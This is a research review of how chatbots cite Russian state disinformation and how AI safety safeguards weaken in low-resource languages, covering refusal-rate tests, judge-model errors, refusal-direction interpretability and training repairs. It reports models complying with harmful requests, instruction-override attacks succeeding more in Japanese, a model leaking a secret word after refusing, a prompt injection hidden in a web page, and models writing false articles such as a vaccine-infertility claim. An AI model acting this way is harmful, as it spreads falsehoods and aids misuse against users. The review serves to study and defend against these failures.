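The choice of questions makes a large difference. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, Russian sources appeared in just over 10% of answers to neutral questions and about 25% of answers to deliberately manipulative ones. Reporters Without Borders went further and asked six chatbots directly for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under European Union sanctions. Three produced full summaries with links and quotations, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). This is a fair test of whether chatbots enforce sanctions, but it doesn't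 show how often they choose such sources themselves, because the user had named the outlets.

The choice of questions can't explain all of the difference between NewsGuard's 33% and the Manchester and Bern study's 5%. Five questions appeared in both tests, and even if all 21 supporting answers in the Manchester and Bern study had come from those five, the rate for those questions would have been only 13%. The tests also used different sets of chatbots, and the Manchester and Bern researchers asked for a yes or no followed by an explanation and sources, which may have encouraged a clear rejection. By the time of their test, a month later, search engines could also find NewsGuard's English report that the claims were false, which may have helped the chatbots reject them.

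The rest may come from what each team counted. The Manchester and Bern researchers accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that mentioned a claim but flagged it as disinformation. They also say it did not publish its full list of questions or its rules for labelling answers, which others would need to recalculate the 33%.

The result depends heavily on the counting rule. In their data, 34 answers (8% of the total) cited a Pravda site, but only four (1%) used it to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation, and a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one said outright that the Pravda site was a source of disinformation. It is hard to decide whether the "conflicting reports" answers should be counted with those that supported a false claim.

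The same problem came up in a test of false claims from r-FBI, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. Euronews (2026) reports that 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way, but others supported them. When asked about processed human meat being sent to Ukrainian warehouses and shops, GPT-4.1 Mini cited an r-FBI article as evidence. Counting citations alone would not distinguish that answer from one that links to r-FBI to debunk it.

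Citations can also understate a source's influence. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources it had used. Claude read more Russian state-aligned sites than Mistral but based its answers on fewer of them.

Language makes the rates even harder to compare. The Latvian study shows that the same assistants, asked about the same election, can cite hostile-state sources more than eight times as often in Russian as in Latvian. An English-only audit, like the Manchester and Bern one, may therefore understate the risk for Russian speakers and overstate it for Latvian speakers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test did not include any low-resource languages either.

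Assistants also use different search engines. According to a memo from the Washington think tank FDD (2026), Claude uses Brave's search and Gemini uses Google's index, while OpenAI has used a mix of Bing and Google. This could partly explain why nearly all of the Pravda citations in the Manchester and Bern study came from Copilot, and why rates varied so much between assistants in Latvia. Location also had an effect in the Manchester and Bern study, where the same English questions led to Russian state-controlled sources less often when asked from Manchester than from Bern.

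For the Katsina story, the search engine may matter more than any difference between models. The Global Disinformation Index's rates of around 70% are the closest match to the nurse's question, but unlike the Hausa website, Russian state outlets also publish in English. Her assistant may find the story only if the name Katsina leads it to search in Hausa too.

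## Safety tests of the same models in different languages

Developers do most safety training in English, so a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with the same request in Hausa. Published estimates of the difference range from zero to about 55 percentage points, depending on the language, the model, and what the researchers count as a safe answer.

### How the tests work

Researchers start with a list of harmful requests in English, such as a request for help secretly finding out where someone lives. They translate the list, give every version to the same model and compare the answers. If the translations are good, a consistent difference in the answers must come from how the model handles the language.

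Researchers often use machine translation and ask native speakers to correct it. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) did this with an existing English list of harmful requests, using Google Translate to translate it into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The native speakers also rewrote the corrected requests as people in their own communities would phrase them, without changing the harmful purpose.

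Researchers usually have a judge model classify the answers, often thousands of them, and have people check some of its decisions. The simplest scheme has two labels, refused and complied. Neither fits an answer that repeats the question, goes off topic or makes no sense, and models produce more of these in low-resource languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, uses three labels, and a native speaker checked a sample of the judge's decisions.

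How a test counts nonsensical answers can greatly change its result. Suppose a model gets 100 harmful requests in Hausa, refuses 50, gives real help with 20 and answers the other 30 with nonsense. In English, it refuses 90 and helps with 10.

| Measure | English | Hausa | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Unsafe compliance, all answers | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Unsafe compliance, leaving out nonsense | 10% | 29% | 19 points |

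All three gaps are correct. The 10-point gap best describes how much more harm the model does in Hausa today. The 40-point gap may be a better guide to future harm, because some answers that are nonsense now could become real help as the model's Hausa improves.

### GPT-4 in 2023 and the research since

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4's safeguards failed for 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, compared with under 15% in high-resource ones. They counted a request as a failure if it got past the safeguards in any of the low-resource languages they tried, so the rate for a single language was lower. The next year, Deng and colleagues found that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

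Both figures appear in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, an August 2026 systematic review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues. The reviewers searched three databases, found about 1,500 papers and kept 50. A Claude model did part of the screening, and the reviewers checked the papers it rejected. The best-replicated finding is that safeguards tend to be weaker in languages with fewer resources. Different teams have found this with different models, requests and languages. One of them, Shen and colleagues (2024), also found that models follow instructions less reliably in these languages, which helps explain the nonsense.

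The review doesn't combine the 50 studies into one estimate, so it is good evidence that a gap exists but weak evidence of its size. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a test that finds no gap. Many of the results are for old or small models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

Language coverage is also uneven. The general-purpose test sets in the review mostly cover between 10 and 17 languages, and others are specific to Kazakh, Indonesian and several languages of South and Southeast Asia. Lemofouet and colleagues list only three test sets for African languages, one of which is mainly about truthfulness.

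The studies differ on how far translation can be trusted. Bell and colleagues (2025) found that translating text into English before checking it for toxicity worked better for most low-resource languages than checking the original. Tan and colleagues (2025) found that training a filter for Singapore on plain translations of examples made it worse. Shukla and colleagues (2026) found that some harms change meaning in translation. These findings are compatible if translation preserves the meaning of ordinary insults but not of threats that depend on local knowledge. Researchers also disagree about whether models refuse by the same internal mechanism in every language.

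### Claude in seven languages

Some developers now publish safety rates by language in their system cards, the reports on their own tests of a new model. In April 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview gave the share of harmful requests that three models answered without giving harmful help:

| Language | Mythos Preview | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.64% | 98.00% | 98.37% |
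| Arabic | 97.90% | 98.93% | 99.71% |
| French | 97.78% | 98.29% | 99.16% |
| Hindi | 98.06% | 99.32% | 99.59% |
| Korean | 98.01% | 98.78% | 99.51% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 97.53% | 98.36% | 99.36% |
| Russian | 97.97% | 98.04% | 99.20% |

These tests don't show the usual gap between languages, and two of the models did worst in English. Opus 4.6 failed on 1.6% of the harmful requests in English and 0.4% in Hindi. It may have been more cautious in Hindi, where it also refused 1.11% of harmless requests, compared with 0.39% in English. Its Hindi answers may also have been less detailed, so fewer counted as help. The differences between languages are far smaller than those of 2023.

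Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, combines results for the same seven languages into one rate. Fable 5.1 avoided giving harmful help 94.67% of the time on its own and 99.53% with the standing instructions it gets on Claude.ai. Those instructions changed its rate by more than language changed the rate of any model in the April table.

None of the seven languages is low-resource. The September card does report Fable 5.1's score on exam-style questions in 42 languages, including Yorùbá, Igbo and Chichewa, where it averaged 94.0%. Anthropic can therefore test what the model knows in Yorùbá, but its published rates for harmful requests don't include that language.

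### Joint tests by government institutes

AI safety institutes from several governments have tested models together, which lets native speakers in each country judge the answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and finds none since.

The second is the most useful for comparing languages, although the models are old. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, with up to about 700 prompts in each. People judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but the report doesn't identify which model is which. Most languages scored slightly below English, and none was more than about 10 to 15 points lower.

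French was only about one point away from English on average, but the gaps on individual tests were larger and went in both directions. Both models scored 6 to 8 points higher in French on one set of questions about private information, and 8 to 10 points higher in English at resisting attempts to override their instructions. On privacy in general, English was 8 points behind the best other language for one model and 14 points behind for the other.

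The largest gap was in Japanese. In the Japanese institute's own test, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. Japanese has plenty of text online, so a shortage of text can't be the only reason safeguards fail outside English.

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that two unnamed models behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of tasks, averaged across nine languages. The first model was safer in English than in other languages, but the second was not, and no language was consistently safer or less safe. With 156 tasks per language, a difference of three tasks changes a rate by about two points.

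### Indic languages

Findings for the languages of India and its neighbours depend on which language the researchers chose. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested 12 of them in *IndicJR*. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, safety fell consistently as a language's resources fell. The models also refused more often when the prompt demanded an answer in a strict data format, but this did not prevent the harmful answers, so a rising refusal rate can be misleading.

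One possible reason is that a single answer can contain both a refusal and the harmful content. In the institutes' Swahili test, a model refused to reveal a secret word and then revealed it.

There is far more text in Hindi than in most Indic languages, and in Anthropic's table, Hindi results are as good as English results or better. Models had much more trouble with Telugu in the joint tests. When the institutes asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological father, one answer described him as a film star, switched into English and discussed where Reese Witherspoon was born. In the agent test, one model answered in Telugu only about half the time. Good results in Hindi are therefore a poor guide to results in Telugu, and results in either language are a poor guide to Indic languages with even less text.

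### African languages and the size of the gap now

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports the largest recent gap, from a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash in Yorùbá, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in the four West African languages. The test used 14 requests, so one more refusal raises a rate by seven points. A difference this big is unlikely to be chance, but its true size could easily be 20 points higher or lower. The refusal rate also doesn't measure how many of the other answers would have helped anyone.

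*AfriGuard* (2026) also found that models refused few unsafe requests in most of the ten African languages it covers, and that they refused more when given English translations of the same requests. Models did better in Amharic and Swahili in some cases.

The weak safeguards in these languages don't seem to come with many needless refusals. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on ordinary medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2% of them in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none in any language.

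| Test | Models | Languages compared with English | Difference from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Six widely published languages | From 0.1 points worse to 0.4 points better |
| Vij and colleagues | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Nine, including Swahili and Telugu | Mostly slightly worse, by 10 to 15 points at most |
| Seah and colleagues | Two unnamed models, as agents | Eight, including Swahili and Telugu | No consistent pattern |
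| Faruna | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yorùbá, Hausa, Igbo and Igala | 35 to 55 points worse |

The safety gap has nearly disappeared in widely published languages, at least for Claude. In languages like Hausa, the gap in refusal rates is probably still tens of percentage points, but that estimate comes from a tiny test of a model that Google has since replaced. A current model could do much better, and a few hundred well-translated requests would be enough to check.

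### Requests that miss local harms

A translated list contains only the harms that its English-speaking writers thought of. In a 2025 study, Inuwa-Dutse found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, when answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A list written in English would be unlikely to mention those products. This failure is also closer to the Katsina story than most safety tests are, because an innocent question produces a dangerous falsehood.

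Translation can also make a request harmless. The Canadian institute judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's poems have been out of copyright since 2016. A prompt about infringing the copyright in *The Waste Land* therefore could not test whether a model would help someone break the law. Other translated prompts kept names in English, so they mixed two languages.

These problems push the measured gap in different directions. Leaving out local harms probably makes a model look safer in Hausa than it is. A clumsy translation can obscure a request's harmful purpose, so the model complies when it would have refused the same request in good Hausa.

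### Judges that misread the answers

The Japanese results show how much depends on the judge. For 400 answers from each model, the judge and the human annotators counted:

| | First model, judge | First model, people | Second model, judge | Second model, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 67 | 152 | 150 | 224 |
| Unacceptable answers | 41 | 81 | 11 | 30 |

The judge caught about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and barely a third of the second's. Its most common mistake across languages was to accept answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. It also missed many refusals, perhaps partly because polite refusals in Japanese are often indirect. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, so a blind check might have found more errors.

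In the same exercise, the judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% of Swahili ones, so judges aren't always worst in the smallest languages. The agent test fits the expected pattern better, since its two judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

A poor judge can make a language look less safe as well as safer. The Kenyan institute found that the judge counted too many Swahili answers as refusals overall, but did not count one that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). In *AfriGuard*, refusal rates in the African languages rose when the researchers replaced the usual judge with their own. They suspect that the usual judge cut off longer texts, which would affect African languages more because the same text takes more tokens in them. Part of the gap between English and African languages in such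 tests may therefore come from the judge rather than the model being tested.

### When weak ability looks like safety or danger

A model that can't write clear Hausa can't give clear harmful instructions in it either. Incoherent answers therefore improve the safety score if researchers count every answer without harmful help as safe, as Anthropic does, but lower it if they count refusals, as Faruna does. This hardly matters for Claude in French, but it could account for a good part of the result in Igala. To deal with this problem, the institutes added a "not applicable" label for answers too confused to judge.

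The agent test contains errors of both kinds. It counted technical failures on harmless tasks as safety failures, and these happened in about 30% of harmless tasks in English. It also counted an agent as safe if it ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, even when the agent had merely copied the text without recognising it as an instruction.

Such errors can easily create a gap between languages, because agents are less capable outside English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Costa-jussà, 2026) tested seven agents on ordinary tasks in ten other languages and found scores 8.8 to 18.4 points lower than in English. The drop persisted in larger models.

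A simple check would be to ask harmless questions of similar difficulty in the same language. If a model explains in good Hausa how to repair a lock but won't explain how to break into a house, its safeguards are probably working. If it can explain neither, the test has measured how well it knows Hausa. As models improve, this check will matter less, but the remaining failures will be more serious because a model that writes Hausa well and doesn't refuse will usually give usable help.

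## Why safety training carries over weakly, and attempts to repair it

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm but not refused. The answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell them apart. The model probably has to learn more of the language if it misses the harm, but it may need only a small adjustment if it already detects it.

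### Directions inside a model

Each layer of a model turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, its activations, which one can picture as a point in space. To find out how a model registers harm, researchers give it a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones. They record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token of each request, and average them within each group. The arrow from the harmless average to the harmful average is the harmfulness direction:

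v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Here μ is a group's average, and dividing by the distance between the averages gives the arrow a length of 1. A new request with activations h gets a score that measures how far along the arrow it lies:

score = h · v

Researchers can compute the direction from English requests and then use it to score Swahili ones. If the harmful Swahili requests score higher than the harmless ones, the model represents harm in Swahili much as it does in English. Researchers separately read the model's replies to see whether it refuses. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, they add some of it to the activations while the model writes and check whether it refuses more often.

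### Harm that does not reach the English boundary

Oppong and colleagues used this method on their harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests in English remains in each language:

retained signal = 100 × (r_English · r_Hausa) / (r_English · r_English)

Each r is the arrow between the two averages in that language, at its full length. A score of 100% would mean that the English difference is fully present in Hausa, and 0% that none of it is. These are the scores for literal translations at the models' sixteenth layer:

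| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

The signal almost vanished, except for Swahili in Llama. Requests that native speakers had rewritten for their own communities gave similar scores, so stiff translation doesn't seem to be the main problem. The researchers conclude that the models learned a boundary between safe and unsafe requests in English, but harmful requests in these languages don't fall on its unsafe side.

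They call this evidence correlational because they measured activations without changing them. They also warn that splitting Amharic words into so many tokens may distort the measurements. A low score shows only that the model does not register harm along the English direction. It could still register harm in some other way.

Some of their own observations point to the other explanation. Mistral answered one harmful Swahili request in fluent, grammatical Swahili, so they argue that it had understood the request but had not connected that understanding to a refusal. They make a similar argument from the nearly identical arrows that the literal and rewritten requests produced. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because measuring both arrows from the same harmless average makes them more alike.

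### Harm that registers without a refusal

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they still distinguished some harmful requests from harmless ones.

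The researchers computed one harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above 0.5 in all of them, including those where the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests.

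But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores overall, so fewer reached the range where the models usually refuse. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it than high-resource ones. This is good evidence that a weak signal causes some of the failures.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the teams measuring different things. Suppose that harmful requests in English score 10 on average, harmless ones score 0, and a model refuses anything above 5. If the averages in a low-resource language are 1 and 0, with little variation around them, the model refuses nothing. Oppong and colleagues would correctly report that 90% of the signal is gone, and Aziz and colleagues would also be correct in reporting that harmful requests still nearly always score higher than harmless ones.

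This can't explain the negative scores. A score of −7.4% for Amharic in Llama means that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones, whereas Aziz and colleagues found that they scored higher for Amharic in their Llama model. The teams used different layers, and one computed its direction from English alone while the other used ten languages. They also used different requests. Aziz and colleagues extended the PolyRefuse collection, which takes its harmful requests from lists written to test safeguards and its harmless ones from everyday instructions. The harmful and harmless requests probably differ in topic and style as well as harm, which would make them easier to separate.

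In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) largely avoided that problem by pairing each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of the same structure and length. In one pair, the requests are for a letter inciting violence against a group and a letter encouraging peace towards it. They trained a separate classifier on the activations for each of 18 languages, so the test could detect harm even if a model represented it differently in each language. In three models, harm was easy to detect in high- and medium-resource languages and in Swahili, with an AUC of at least 0.85. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell close to chance in the later layers.

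So both accounts can be right for different languages. In languages that a model handles moderately well, the signal of harm is often too weak to cause a refusal. In languages it barely handles, the signal itself may fade. Most of the failures Ifebi and colleagues found were mixed, with some sign of harm but too little to trigger a refusal.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found a similar gradient in Qwen2.5 14B. She measured how cleanly harmful and harmless requests separate, on a scale where 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they are far apart. English scored 0.356, Belarusian 0.169, and Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir all less than 0.09. Adding the English direction to strengthen the refusal signal cut the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 24.7% to 1% in Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian, but only from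 92% to 43% in Tajik and from 88% to 41% in Bashkir. The Tajik and Bashkir rates may overstate the danger, because she counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance, even if it was nonsense.

Results from a larger model built for Indian languages fit the action account better. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle layers, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages were nearly the same (cosine similarity 0.90). In the later layers, the model relied on different components in each language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the components most associated with harm in English and in the Indian languages fell from 0.43 in the middle layers to 0.03 in the last layer.

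When the researchers added the harmfulness direction at every step of generating an answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. The model could evidently refuse in these languages, but the signal had been too weak to make it do so.

These tests require access to a model's activations, so nobody outside the companies can repeat them on Claude or GPT models. The results come from models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, and the mix of failures in the largest models could be quite different.

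### How much safety training does carry over

Safety training does carry over to some extent, if weakly. *LSR* cites an earlier finding that a common form of safety training reduced harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages and 20% in low-resource ones. Oppong and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which training on English preferences improved safety in other languages. However, they object that the studies relied on literal translations and mostly covered languages with more text.

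Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *LASA*. They used six existing methods to train two models on safety examples in English, Chinese and Korean only, then tested them in other languages. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers in two of the other languages, using translated requests from two sets, MultiJail and HarmBench. The last column gives the results for LASA, the researchers' own repair.

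| Model and test | Language | Before | Best existing method | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | Swahili | 46% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | Bengali | 39% | 9% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | Swahili | 58% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | Bengali | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiJail | Swahili | 56% | 44% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiJail | Bengali | 27% | 11% | 5% |
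| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | Swahili | 86% | 56% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | Bengali | 52% | 14% | 16% |

Ordinary training with no Bengali examples cut unsafe Bengali answers by at least half in both models. In Swahili, the same examples worked well for Llama but much less well for Qwen, and on MultiJail one method left Qwen's rate of unsafe answers one percentage point higher than before.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that training on high-resource languages alone reduced Gemma 2 9B's unsafe answers to 1.16% on a multilingual test. But the model may already have given few unsafe answers. In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured only 3.4% for the same model before any extra training, on a test of the same name in four languages.

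Safety training seems to transfer better to languages the model already knows well and to languages closely related to those used in the training. A review by Lemofouet and colleagues found that it mainly helps languages that are well represented in pretraining. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) found that it carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech, and that training in English alone didn't make models safe in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm.

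### Strengthening the signal while the model runs

If a model's internal signal that a request is harmful is too weak, one repair is to detect that signal and strengthen it. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from high-resource languages, then adjusted its flagging threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in each target language. When the classifier flags a request, the system adds the harmfulness direction as the model writes its reply, without changing the model's weights.

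Across the six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Without the examples in the target language, the method still helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse.

The remaining failures also show the limits of the action account. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that still got through. In Qwen, the classifier had caught 68% of such requests and the system had added the direction to strengthen the signal, but the model still didn't refuse. Adjusting the classifier's threshold wouldn't help with those requests.

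### Training at the layer where languages meet

LASA is a more thorough repair, which uses the middle layers where a model groups text more by meaning than by language. It has three steps:

1. Find the layer. The researchers give the model the same requests in several languages. At each layer, they measure how tightly the activations group by meaning and how tightly they group by language, and choose the layer where the first score exceeds the second by the most. This was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B.
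2. Train a small classifier on that layer's activations to recognise harmful requests, using only English, Chinese and Korean. The model itself stays fixed during this step.
3. Train the model to use the classifier's verdict. If the classifier flags a request, the system adds a sentence saying that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language.

Because a Swahili request lies close to its English translation at the chosen layer, a classifier trained without any Swahili can often recognise it. With the classifier at that layer, Llama's average rate of unsafe answers over ten languages and both tests fell from 24.7% to 2.8%, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 18.8% to 4.1%. When the researchers put the classifier at Llama's last layer instead, the average was 8.0%, worse than the best existing method.

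The improvement was largest for Swahili in Qwen, where ordinary training had done least. In Bengali on HarmBench, however, the best existing method did slightly better in both models. The Swahili figures are less certain than the rest. In a check of 200 answers, GPT-4o's judgments matched those of people 96.5% of the time overall but only 80% of the time in Swahili.

LASA seems to do little harm to general ability. Average scores on tests of knowledge, conversation and mathematics rose slightly for both Llama and Qwen, although Qwen lost almost two points on the conversation test in languages other than English. But these tests contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they could easily miss a model that now refuses ordinary questions about medicines or computer security.

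### Learning from the model's own behaviour in English

LASA still needs written examples of good answers, but the method in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs only the harmful requests and their translations, because the model acts as its own teacher.

Suppose the request is in Bengali. One copy of the model, the teacher, gets the request in both Bengali and English, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Its English safeguards should then lead it to refuse in Bengali. The student, which starts as an identical copy, gets only the Bengali request. For each token of an answer, the method compares the two copies' probabilities for every possible next token, then adjusts only the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

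Some tokens matter more than others. The "cannot" in "I cannot help with that" decides whether the answer is a refusal, while many other words make little difference. The method therefore gives each token a weight:

weight = (1 − u) × (1 − p)

Here u is the teacher's uncertainty about the next token, from 0 to 1, and p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's top-ranked token. If the teacher ranks "cannot" first with low uncertainty (u = 0.1) and the student assigns it a probability of 0.1, the weight is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Once the student's probability reaches 0.95, the weight drops to 0.045, and training concentrates on other tokens.

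The researchers trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. When the student model wrote the practice answers, Llama 3 8B's failure rate on MultiJail fell from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese, although neither language was in the training data. The average across all ten languages tested fell from 21.2% to 2.0%.

Qwen3 8B improved much less. Its Swahili failures fell from 94.9% to 63.8% with the better of the two versions, in which the teacher writes the practice answers. The test counts unusable answers as failures, and they made up 57.1 of those 63.8 points, while unsafe answers made up 6.7. The model often reached a safe response in its English reasoning but then failed to write it in Swahili. The researchers don't report how much of the original 94.9% was unusable, so the drop could partly reflect better Swahili rather than safer behaviour.

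Llama's score on a multilingual knowledge test stayed at 48.2%, and its mathematics score rose from 56.0% to 58.1%. Ordinary training on written answers cut the knowledge score to 17.7%. Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English request cut it to 18.6%, perhaps because the model learned to produce a stock refusal instead of using its English safeguards. The method relies on good translations and on a model that is already safe in English, so it would pass on any gaps in the English safeguards.

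### Limiting what training changes

Xie and colleagues tried to protect the model's general ability by restricting what safety training could change. They looked for individual numbers in the activations that respond more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones, and kept those that did so in all six languages they examined. These made up only 0.12% to 0.15% of the numbers they analysed. They then trained the model on harmful requests paired with safe answers in several languages, letting the training change only those numbers directly.

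Unsafe answers fell from 26.5% to 5.3% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.4% to 7.5% in Qwen3 8B. In five languages that were not used to choose the numbers, including Javanese, the average fell from 18.7% to 4.8% in Llama and from 14.4% to 9.0% in Qwen. The same training without the restriction made both models slightly safer, but their mathematics scores fell by 9 and 12 points. With the restriction, Llama lost one point and Qwen gained two.

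None of the four teams tested their repairs in Hausa, and success in Swahili may not carry over to it. Yang and colleagues found that their classifier recognised harm in Swahili better in models that scored higher on knowledge tests in Swahili, with smaller gains once a model was fairly good at the language. LASA would probably help less in a model with poor Hausa, and the same should be true of any repair that relies on meanings the model already shares between languages. For languages a model handles poorly, it may be simpler to translate the request into English first. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that translation and extra processing in English helped smaller models and low-resource languages, but did little for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

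## Whether weaker safeguards let planted claims through

Models refuse fewer harmful requests in many low-resource languages, but this does not by itself show that planted text gets through more easily there. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which is about producing safety training data in many languages, says that low-resource languages "open an easy attack vector for misuse", but it is referring to harmful requests. Extending the point to planted text takes several more steps. If developers pay less attention to Hausa, they may be less likely to filter the Katsina story out of the training data. The model may then be less likely to recognise the story as false, the assistant less likely to question the source, and the company less likely to notice and fix the problem. The story could also spread from Hausa into English answers.

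The safeguards that matter here are filters on training data, training for accuracy, checks on sources and later correction. Any of them could be weaker in Hausa, but a low refusal rate doesn't show that they are, because it measures how often a model declines harmful requests and the nurse's question is not harmful.

Refusals do matter at one point, which is when someone asks a model to write the false articles in the first place.

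### Asking models to write false articles

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Lie or Not to Lie?* with a set of requests called GlobalLies. They collected false claims that fact-checkers had debunked in eight regions, including Nigeria, Nepal and the United States, and turned them into 440 requests for articles. One request was for an article saying that an HPV vaccine developed in Nigeria causes infertility. They translated every request into eight languages. Native speakers on the team then read all 3,520 answers from each model and marked whether it had written the article or refused. On a trial sample of 100 answers, the annotators agreed 97% of the time.

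The models usually wrote the article, even in English. Llama 3.3 70B wrote it for 68% of the claims about the United States and 69% of those about Nigeria when asked in English, and for more than 97% of the claims about every region when asked in Nepali. GPT-4o wrote 77% of the articles about Cameroon when asked in English, 93% in French and 100% in Urdu.

Igbo has much less text than the other seven languages, yet GPT-4o agreed less often in Igbo than in the others. Khan and colleagues suggest that this model tends to refuse when its knowledge is poor. If so, weak ability in a language can sometimes protect against misuse.

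In a larger test, the researchers replaced the countries, cities and people in the requests with equivalents from 195 countries and sent almost 670,000 requests to Llama. Llama also judged the answers, having matched human verdicts 89.9% of the time in the smaller test. The table shows how often Llama wrote the article when the request named a country. The last column is for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests before they reach an assistant.

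| Language of the request | Llama wrote the article | Llama Guard 3 flagged the request |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 90.1% | 33.8% |
| Nepali | 81.1% | 42.2% |
| Arabic | 80.2% | 46.7% |
| English | 77.4% | 42.6% |
| Igbo | 75.9% | 9.1% |
| Urdu | 73.9% | 50.3% |
| French | 70.3% | 37.8% |
| Farsi | 61.6% | 31.9% |

English was the safest language in the smaller test, but here four others did better. The judge's lower reliability in Igbo may account for some of the change. The substitutions may also have mattered, because a well-known falsehood about the United States becomes unfamiliar when it is about Eswatini. Khan and colleagues found no significant link between how often models complied in a language and that language's share of a large web corpus, though with eight languages they could have detected only a strong link.

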